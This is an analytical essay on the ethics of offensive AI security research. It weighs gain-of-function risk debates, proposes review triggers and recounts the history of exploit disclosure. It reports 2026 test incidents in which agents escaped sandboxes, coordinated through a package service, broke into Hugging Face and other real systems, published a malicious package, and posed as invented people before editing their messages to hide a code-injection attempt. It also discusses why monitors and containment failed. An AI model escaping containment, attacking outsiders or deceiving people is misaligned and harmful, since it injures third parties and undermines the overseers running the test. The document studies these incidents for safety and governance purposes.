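4. **Deaths.** Between 1% and 60% of those infected would die. The upper figure is close to the recorded death rate for H5N1 in humans.

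The result is an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. These are averages over many imagined years, in nearly all of which nobody would die. The published arithmetic seems to contain an error. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Their lower estimate of 2,000 expected deaths is consistent with the 17 million figure.

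They wrote that the estimate might be too high, for example because most such laboratories take extra precautions and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It might also be too low, because some countries have laxer standards and because the calculation counts deaths but no other harm.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that the general record of laboratory infections was little evidence of the risk at his own laboratory. He started from the fact that none of the reported American infections involved a virus, then lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution his laboratory took.

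| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 person-years | below 1.4 in 100,000 per worker per year |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | divided by 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | reduced by 65% |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | reduced by 80% |
| **Chance of infection** | **about 1 in 10 million per worker per year** |
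| Chance of onward spread in earlier estimates | 5% to 60% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | divided by 100 |
| Quarantine | divided by 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | divided by 2 |
| **Chance of onward spread** | **2.5 to 30 in a million** |

Fouchier concluded that, with ten people working in the laboratory, an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He also thought a 60% death rate was unrealistic because mild cases of H5N1 go unrecorded.

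Fouchier was right that a laboratory with airtight cabinets should be safer than average. But several of the largest reductions in his risk estimate are assumptions, as he acknowledged for the factor of ten. He also treats the precautions as independent, but a worker who failed to notice an exposure would miss both the antiviral drugs and the quarantine.

The absence of viral infections is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out that the true rate of an event nobody has observed could still be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years, or about 0.15%, not much below their original 0.2%. They added that workers had caught viruses in or from high-security laboratories in several other countries, including the United Kingdom and Singapore, and that laboratories commonly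 under-report infections.

The two estimates of the yearly chance of an outbreak from one laboratory differ by a factor of at least three million. Gryphon Scientific, which the US government hired to assess the risks and benefits, produced an estimate much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year.

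Deciding whether such work needs review may not require an exact figure. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate were a thousand times too high, the expected toll would still be two deaths per laboratory every year, far more than an ethics board would normally tolerate. The risk is negligible only if the true figure is close to Fouchier's, and reviewers should be reluctant to accept such a figure from the person who wants to run the experiment.

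### How far the comparison with AI holds

Offensive AI resembles gain-of-function research in several ways. Agents have escaped from tests and attacked outsiders, although nobody has accident records as long as those Lipsitch and Inglesby used. The knowledge is dual use. Thieves can also take a dangerous tool from a careful owner. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows exploit secret until the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that disrupted hospitals across England.

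However, the worst case is usually much smaller for a computer attack than for a flu pandemic. A pandemic spreads through the whole population by itself, whereas most computer attacks affect the organisations the attacker chooses, and a broken database seldom kills anyone. The expected number of deaths from an ordinary demonstration would be very close to zero, so the virologists' argument applies only to agents that could disable essential services or spread widely.

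Cost is another difference. Happe and colleagues point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse, while using or copying an ordinary language model costs very little. This weakens the case for review in one respect, because if a board stops one team, another can often do the same work cheaply. It also makes a leak worse, because someone who steals an agent may only need to run it, while a thief who steals a virus still needs the skill and equipment to grow it.

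Defenders can also fix a software flaw, sometimes within hours, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Microsoft had released a fix for the stolen Windows exploit two months before WannaCry, and most victims were organisations that had not installed it. A review board for offensive AI could therefore often recommend a delay until a fix is widely installed, whereas a virology board might have to forbid the work.

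Defenders need many of the same tools as attackers. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent, but the model's safeguards made it refuse. According to Happe and colleagues, the company had to switch to a model that anyone can download. Vaccine researchers sometimes need dangerous viruses too, but very few doctors do, while security staff routinely use attack tools. Broad restrictions would therefore do more damage in computer security than in medicine.

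Deliberate misuse is also a greater concern for offensive AI than for gain-of-function research. The dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier was mainly about accidents, and Gryphon judged misuse to be about as serious a danger as accidents. Misuse of an attack agent is probably a far greater danger than an accident, because criminals can use the agent for profit without endangering themselves. Reviewers would therefore mainly have to assess what the work would let attackers do that they cannot already do.

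### What should trigger a review

Happe and colleagues propose adapting the biologists' rules to offensive AI. The most dangerous capabilities would need safeguards similar to biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with pathogens. Before developers published a new security model, special review boards would judge how it might spread and who might misuse it. If a model could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, for example, Happe and colleagues think researchers should test it only in isolation and not release it openly.

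Existing ethics boards mostly protect the people who take part in a study, so an agent that attacks only simulated machines gives them little to review. The proposed boards would fill that gap, but they would review work only when it is ready to publish, as the American biosecurity board did in 2011. The ferret experiments suggest that this is too late for the most dangerous work, and that reviewers should see those plans before anyone builds the agent.

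Reviewers could not look at every plan, so much depends on what triggers a review. A list, like the one of 15 pathogens, is easy to apply, but a list of AI models would be out of date within months. It seems better to define the trigger by what the finished agent could do, as the American rules did for viruses from 2017, a change Epstein considers a major advance. Some researchers objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment beforehand. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to find out whether anyone should have started it. The 2024 policy gave a usable standard, under which a result counts if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood.

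A reasonable trigger for offensive AI might have two conditions:

- Specialists would expect the agent to do something that freely available tools cannot.
- If it escaped or someone misused it, it could seriously harm many people outside the test, for example by disabling essential services or by exploiting widely used software that has no fix.

The substation agent would meet both. Claude Mythos Preview probably would too, since Anthropic said it could find thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. The ARTEMIS agent, which found mostly ordinary weaknesses on a university network, would probably meet neither. CodeWall's agent would probably not qualify either, because it exploited an old kind of flaw at a single company.

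A review designed for dangerous capabilities would probably have let CodeWall go ahead. The objections to its attack on McKinsey concern permission and restraint, and they would apply equally to a human hacker with ordinary skills. A separate rule could require a board to review every uninvited attack on a live system beforehand. The board could have told CodeWall to contact McKinsey first, or to stop at the first real record. But it could not have given permission on McKinsey's behalf, and a company might present the board's approval as the target's permission.

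A board's approval of an agent should lapse when the agent's model changes substantially. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of Cochise, a research agent, rose 16- to 25-fold with a newer generation of models. Anyone can swap the model inside an agent, perhaps long after a board has approved it.

When NIH funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, it required the researchers to stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours if their work may have crossed into the forbidden category. A developer of offensive AI could likewise agree in advance to stop a test if the agent contacted a machine outside the approved network or completed an attack that the developer had assumed in the test plan it could not carry out. This works only if someone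 watches the test and reports honestly.

Honest reporting is also a problem at the start, because researchers decide whether their own project needs review. The survey of biosafety professionals suggests many may get this wrong. Under the 2026 policy, the review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. A board for offensive AI would need a similar power.

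A review board would also need authority over private companies. The American rules apply to institutions that receive federal money, and Epstein says that extending the 2024 policy to privately funded research would require a new law or new regulations under an existing one. This gap is significant in virology, but it would be much worse for offensive AI, because private companies build the most capable models. A board that copied the virologists' system exactly would review university prototypes but have no power over OpenAI, Anthropic or CodeWall.

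### Attackers who ignore the rules

Critics say that review slows down only the people trying to help, because criminals won't submit their plans to a board. Happe and colleagues accept that neither regulation nor voluntary codes can restrain malicious hackers.

Criminals ignore review, but the danger that review addresses comes largely from careful people. Critics of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work feared that the viruses might escape or that somebody might copy them, not that either scientist wanted to start a pandemic. Criminals can likewise benefit from an AI agent that a well-meaning laboratory built and lost, so a board that reviews laboratories can sometimes limit what criminals have.

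The critics have a stronger case when attackers already have the capability. Delaying a study of something that any criminal can download protects nobody and leaves defenders less prepared. The first condition of the trigger exempts such work. A version of the No Blue Sky principle could cover the opposite extreme, where attackers are unlikely to acquire a capability for years and a laboratory that builds it creates the threat it hopes to prevent. The hard cases are capabilities that attackers might acquire soon, and reasonable experts will disagree about how soon.

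Review can also disrupt research, as the suspended tuberculosis projects show. Something similar happened in computer security after 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on arms exports, added intrusion software to its controls. Happe and colleagues describe how the new rules hindered routine work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. After protests from researchers and large companies, the United States declined to adopt the original wording, and governments narrowed it. Happe and colleagues conclude that any future controls need a tight definition and explicit exemptions for research, and that security specialists should help write them.

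Delay does more harm in AI than in virology. The new American review body is supposed to decide within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and a company whose network is under attack cannot wait that long. Review should therefore cover developing new offensive capabilities and leave defenders free to use existing tools.

Even a narrow review might give an advantage to a less careful competitor, perhaps in a country without such rules. How much this matters depends on how far behind the competitor is. If it is only a few months behind, refusing to approve a demonstration gains only a few months. The delay could still be worthwhile if the laboratory uses it to warn software makers and help them fix the flaws the agent would exploit.

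## Whether an autonomous agent can be kept to its intended target

Owners' consent, tests on copies and prior review work best if an agent attacks only what its operator meant it to attack. If an agent leaves a consenting client's network and reaches another firm's, that firm becomes a target without having consented, and the contract between the tester and the client does not protect it.

The risk that an autonomous agent would stray from its intended target was mostly theoretical until 2026. Between January and July of that year, agents in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted outsiders. All the tests used artificial targets, which should have put nobody outside the laboratory at risk.

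### Three kinds of unpredictability

Happe and colleagues argue that offensive agents are unpredictable in their behaviour, their impact and their users.

The behaviour of autonomous agents is unpredictable because the underlying model selects each action partly by chance, and the reasons it gives afterwards may be made up. Their impact is also unpredictable because they pursue a broad goal with many tools, and because outsiders can redirect them. For example, an agent that scans a web page containing hidden instructions may follow them and attack a different site.

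An agent's users are unpredictable because running one takes little skill. Penetration testers traditionally learned professional ethics along with the techniques. Someone who only tells an agent what to attack has skipped that training and may not recognise when the agent is about to do something dangerous.

Older tools had some of these properties. A fuzzer, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks, has unpredictable results, but it produces only a list of faults. Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made exploits, let many more people carry out attacks, but a person still chose each target. Happe and colleagues think that when older tools lacked one kind of limit, another kind made up for it, and that agents remove all of these limits at once.

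The third kind of unpredictability contributed little to the accidents of 2026, because the users were some of the most expert organisations in the field. Since even they had accidents, there is reason to worry about what would happen with a novice in charge.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing unreleased and recent models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability in order to design suitable safeguards, so it switched off many of the usual ones. It gave the agents no direct internet access and meant each to work alone.

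According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied their software packages, then used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

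OpenAI brought in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the test answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a flag was obtained, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

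Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway. Another paused over whether to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. A rule requiring the owner's permission is not designed for cases where agents in effect give permission to each other.

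The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also stored stolen material in a customer's account on another, unnamed service, and took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets.

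METR's investigation is valuable because the investigators read material that OpenAI would not normally show anyone, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It was also limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI set the period they could study and was allowed to redact non-public information. METR took no payment, but it admits that it made some judgement calls partly with the risk in mind that other companies might stop inviting investigators in.

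### A fictional company with a real name

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which agents had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. The agents had to find a flag inside a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open.

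OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes and designed new zero-day exploits. Happe and colleagues write that Anthropic's agents did the same, but those agents went out through an open connection and used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

In four of the six runs, the scenario's fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real site and attacked it instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, and later reported that the model had also deleted records.

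In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, to trick an employee of the fictional company into installing it. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database. The model had no prior information about the security company, so the company could not have been on any list of targets to avoid.

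In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The company had missed it in its first search because it did not realise that the tests involved also had internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

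Irregular's other customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) says that one of its models also attacked a real site with the fictional target's name, and OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) lists Meta's models as well. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real company, but that they missed this little-known site. Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular's phrase fits the shared name but not the open connection, which affected all of Anthropic's incidents.

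### The British test with the internet switched on

The UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an accident during a test meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

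In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

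iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the model took two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but in several cases it credits human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The people who were vigilant were mostly outsiders who had not agreed to take part. They lost at least some time, and strangers who did not exist had lied to them.

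### How long the outsiders waited

Under both the law and the Menlo principles, it is important to tell people what has happened to them, but a tester cannot do so without first noticing it.

| Accident | Agents reached outsiders | Tester found out | Tester told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | from April | 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
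| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | by September |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | by about 4 August |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. According to The Decoder, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked it, as an ordinary customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

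OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents then overloaded the package service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests three days later, and the agents escaped again the next day.

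The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions and would probably never have learned of them without the review. Anthropic told them about three days after identifying the incidents, which is reasonable, but by then the earliest intrusion was about three months old or more. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

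AISI did best, because its security team spotted unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had been active for three days by then, and the alert came from general network monitoring that was not designed for the test.

All three organisations have since tightened their procedures:

- OpenAI now requires a second system to read the models' written reasoning during any test in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
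- Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July. It has since added monitoring and set conditions that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR.
- AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and a rule that staff must justify internet access each time.

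### How three models reacted to a real target

Anthropic's July report included a hopeful comparison of three models. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided it wasn't, partly because it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that the scene was staged. The newest model stopped on its own. The company said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the incidents were "not part of a controlled, experimental comparison" and that it would need more tests to be confident.

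The warning was justified. The models had faced different scenarios, and two had only one run each. When Anthropic later restarted the newest model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also changed its view of the other two models. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now considers Mythos 5 the most worrying, although it is newer than Opus 4.7, so the apparent trend disappears.

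The experiments on Mythos 5 are better evidence about containment than the original comparison. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could tell that the systems were real, but it almost never did so during a task.

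Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not make it noticeably less likely to go ahead. Explicitly telling it that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of these trials it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

In July Anthropic blamed the accidents mainly on the test set-up, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed. The same caution applies to excusing an agent because it thought its target was fake, since most of the evidence for that belief is the agent's own statements.

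### What might hold an agent back

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent which systems it may attack. Anthropic did not do this in its instructions, and it thought clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The British test gives reason to doubt that such limits are enough. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. The instructions did not specify how the agents could use the internet, and some of the agents treated this as a gap.

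Reminders also become less effective within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a statement of the permitted targets immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when the statement came three steps earlier. An offensive agent may take thousands of steps, so a rule at the top of its instructions is a weak restraint unless it is repeated throughout the run.

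Monitoring by another AI looks more promising. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But Anthropic found that a similar monitor of its own would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Both companies made these estimates after they knew what to look for, which makes any monitor look more effective than it is.

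Blocking traffic to unapproved addresses is the most direct method because it does not depend on the agent's judgement. It would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents and, apparently, AISI's. It did not contain OpenAI's agents, which had the time and skill to find new flaws in the barrier itself. A barrier that depends on ordinary commercial software is only as secure as that software, and the agents that most need containment are also the most able to find its flaws.

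It also matters whether the task has a legitimate solution. Of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. AISI had set up some of its tasks incorrectly, so the agents believed they had no permitted way to succeed. The model in Anthropic's January incident had tried to abort. Giving an agent a permitted way to give up might prevent more accidents than another warning would, though some of AISI's agents strayed even when they had everything they needed.

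When a system's owner has consented to a live test, these findings support supervising the agent closely, as in the ARTEMIS study. An operator who leaves an agent unsupervised on a live network relies mostly on the agent to keep to its intended target.

### How often agents stray

Anthropic's July figures seem to allow a simple estimate of the risk. Six affected runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Suppose that every run carries this same small risk and that the runs are independent. The chance that 10,000 runs all stay inside is then

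(1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.65

so the chance that at least one strays is about 35%. A large developer may run that many tests for a single model. On this estimate, a risk that looks negligible for one run becomes close to an even bet after 16,000 or so.

But the runs were not independent. Four of the six used the scenario with the real company's name, in which any model that looked for the target on the open internet would find the same website. Most of the risk came from the scenario, so a laboratory could run a sound scenario 10,000 times without an accident and then have several accidents in a hundred runs of a faulty one.

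Counting three incidents instead of six runs gives a rate of 1 in 47,000 runs, or about a 19% chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs. This estimate is still crude because the number of different scenarios probably matters more than the number of runs, and Anthropic has not published the number of scenarios. When runs fail in clusters, accidents are rarer than the simple calculation implies, but each one does more damage.

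The fourth incident makes the rate even more doubtful. It came from a group of tests outside the 141,006, so it would be wrong to add one to the six and divide by the old total. Dividing seven by 481 million would be worse, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacks. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, which is compatible with Anthropic's figure but covers several developers' models.

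The AISI results show that the risk depends heavily on the set-up. The overall rate was ten runs in 122, or about 1 in 12. Only one of those ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 seems to account for the other nine, out of 43 attempts, or roughly one in five. These agents had open internet access and a very hard task. Applying Anthropic's average to such a test would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost 2,000.

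In the Hugging Face attack, independence failed in a more troubling way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but one agent left a message where others could find it, and each discovery made the next break-in easier. The agents were therefore not the separate trials that a statistician would naturally have assumed. Virologists who argue about accident rates don't face this problem, because viruses in different laboratories can't share ways to escape.

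So there is no general accident rate for offensive agents, and a developer who quotes an accident rate should say which scenarios, models and barriers it covers. The figures suggest that a few thousand successful runs in one environment are weak evidence that an agent will stay within bounds in another.

### Who is answerable

A test usually involves three parties: the operator who starts it, the company that made the model, and the provider that built the environment. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was all three, so there is little dispute about who was responsible. In the Irregular case, the provider chose the unlucky name, Anthropic made the model and told the model it was offline, and both could have checked the connection. In the British case, AISI designed the conditions and ran the test, while Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models that would attack strangers.

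Traditionally, someone who delegates a task remains responsible for its foreseeable consequences. Happe and colleagues apply this to the user of an offensive agent, who can therefore never pass all the responsibility to the maker of the tool or the model. They also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's broader theory of distributed moral responsibility, which concerns cases where many people each do something harmless but the combined result is bad. Under this theory, everyone who causally contributed is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though particular circumstances can override this.

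The theory fits the Irregular accidents quite well. Choosing a name for an imaginary company is harmless on its own, and so is telling a model that it is offline. Combined with an open connection, they led to a break-in. If each party is fully responsible, neither can answer the victim's complaint by blaming the other.

But the theory covers very many people. The firm that wrote OpenAI's faulty package service contributed causally to the attack on Hugging Face, as did the researchers who unintentionally put impossible tasks into ExploitGym and the Hugging Face users who had left their credentials in public view. It would be strange to hold all of them fully responsible, so the overriding circumstances must largely determine how responsible each of them is.

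Foreseeability is the most obvious limit on a toolmaker's blame. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds an agent with the best safeguards available. Years later, somebody puts a much more capable model into it, and the new model gets round the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. Blaming the toolmaker would mean judging an old decision by knowledge that did not exist when it was made. The toolmaker still contributed to the outcome and may have a duty to help, but is not culpable in the ordinary sense.

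This objection is weaker for the 2026 accidents than it first appears. OpenAI might not have foreseen in April that its agents would organise themselves through a package service, but after the alert of 27 June it had evidence that they were doing so. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Irregular already had a procedure for checking names, so it had foreseen that kind of accident, at least in general terms. Now that these reports have appeared, no professional tester can reasonably claim to have been unable to foresee that an agent might stray from its target.

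Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to ImmuniWeb. ImmuniWeb adds that it is unsettled whether Anthropic, Irregular or both owe the primary legal duty to the organisations whose systems the agents entered. The federal charging policy helps victims less because it depends on what the defendant knew, and nobody at Anthropic knew that its models had reached real systems.

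A victim needs to be told promptly and needs someone to help with repairs and pay for them. The operator is best placed to do this because it has the logs and decided to start the run. It can then recover the cost from the test provider or the model maker, depending on who was at fault. Anthropic came close to this position in July when it said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has compensated anyone.

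### Whether an accident may serve as an advertisement

An accidental intrusion can be impressive evidence of what a model can do. In its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) referred to AISI's simulated tests and wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". It then encouraged defenders to apply for access to its cyber models. Hugging Face joined that access programme, and the statement ended with a warm comment from its chief executive.

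There is a good case for publishing such evidence. The damage has already happened, and other companies need to know that agents can combine unknown flaws to get into a well-run business. Withholding the evidence would do more for OpenAI's reputation than for computer security. Learning from the statement that better tools existed may also have made defenders safer.

Using the accident to attract customers is harder to defend. Hugging Face did not agree to be used in a demonstration, and its staff spent days cleaning up. If an accident brings in business, a company has a little less reason to pay for containment. This incentive is probably weak for OpenAI, which says the incident held up its research at significant cost. It could be stronger for a small startup such as CodeWall, whose break-ins were its best publicity. Outsiders might then find it hard to tell an accident from a demonstration.

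The evidence is much better verified than CodeWall's, because the victim detected the attack independently and outside investigators read the transcripts. But it is little help to a customer in judging how often one agent on an ordinary subscription would succeed, because the accident involved hundreds of agents running with an enormous amount of computing power and without the safeguards that customers get. Irregular, which has its own reasons to play the matter down, maintains that its incident shows nothing notable about any model's abilities, since the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken in.

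Warnings are hard to tell from advertisements by their wording, because a warning that a model is dangerously capable is also flattering to its maker. A better guide is whether the company also publishes what a salesperson would leave out. OpenAI's August reports are hard to read as marketing because they describe the missed alerts and the pointless motive for the attack. The July statement, made earlier in the investigation, included fewer such details but already contained the invitation to apply for access. A company could reasonably keep such invitations out of its incident reports and ask the victim before mentioning the break-in to a customer.

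## Whether to publish working exploits and attack agents

A laboratory that keeps its agent contained can still put other people at risk by publishing the code. Anyone who downloads the agent can choose its targets and remove any limits its makers built in. For over thirty years, security researchers have regularly had to make a smaller version of this decision when they choose whether to publish code that exploits a single flaw.

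### From Bugtraq to the 90-day deadline

In 1988 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disabled a large part of the early internet. The US government responded by funding a centre called CERT to collect reports of vulnerabilities. CERT passed each report to the software's maker and usually published nothing until a fix was ready, which could take a very long time. Scott Chasin founded the mailing list Bugtraq in 1993 for people who were tired of waiting. Subscribers posted full details of flaws, often with working exploits.

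The best-known criticism of publishing exploits came from Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, after a year in which worms such as Code Red and Nimda had done billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that all five of the worms he listed used flaws for which step-by-step instructions had been published. Some even reused the published code and file names. Culp thought the instructions did nothing for defenders, since an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publication had not frightened people into acting, since few had installed the patches that makers released as much as a year before the worms arrived. Culp wanted researchers to announce which products had a flaw, what damage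 it could do and how to fix it, but to leave out the method.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied within weeks. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) described Microsoft as leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities. Schneier defended full disclosure at greater length in a 2007 essay, arguing that companies treat vulnerabilities as a publicity problem because the flaws harm users much more than they harm the company. By his account, companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately, or threatened to sue them. When researchers announced a flaw without the details, companies called it theoretical. They began to patch routinely only after researchers published everything. Schneier agrees that companies should get a head start on fixing a flaw, but thinks this works only while researchers can threaten full disclosure.

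Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, took the opposing view in the 2007 debate. According to a notice that smcalearney (2007) posted to Bugtraq on behalf of the essay's publisher, Ranum considered disclosure a marketing ploy that had mostly created a grey market in exploits.

Culp and Schneier were partly arguing about different periods. Schneier's argument concerns the time before a patch exists, when the maker needs a reason to write one. The worms Culp cited struck after the makers had released patches but before users had installed them. A researcher can therefore use the threat of publication to press the maker for a patch and still hold back the exploit until users have had time to install the patch.

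In 2000, CERT began giving software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero introduced a 90-day deadline in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that are nearly ready. Since 2021, Project Zero has normally waited 30 days after a patch to publish technical details if the maker meets the deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days to fix it. Project Zero reported in 2019 that makers had fixed more than 95% of its findings in time, though nobody knows how many they would have fixed without a deadline.

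### What the Slammer worm borrowed

In May 2002 a bank in Frankfurt hired David Litchfield's company, NGSSoftware, to attack its database servers. The servers ran Microsoft's SQL Server 2000, and the bank had secured them well, so Litchfield looked for new flaws in a copy of the software in his laboratory. He found several. With the most important one, anyone who could reach the server could send it a single message that overflowed a fixed area of its memory and ran their own code.

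In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recounts that he sent Microsoft an exploit and asked whether he could speak about the flaws at the Black Hat conference that August. Microsoft agreed and released a patch before the talk. There, Litchfield demonstrated his code and warned that the flaws might lead to the next big worm. Apart from the release of the code, this was close to a model of coordinated disclosure.

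The worm, called Slammer, appeared on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it spread so fast because the whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted into one message that needed no reply. An infected server could therefore send copies as quickly as its internet connection allowed. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses and thought the true number was higher. The worm's traffic overwhelmed networks, although it contained no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of their data-entry terminals.

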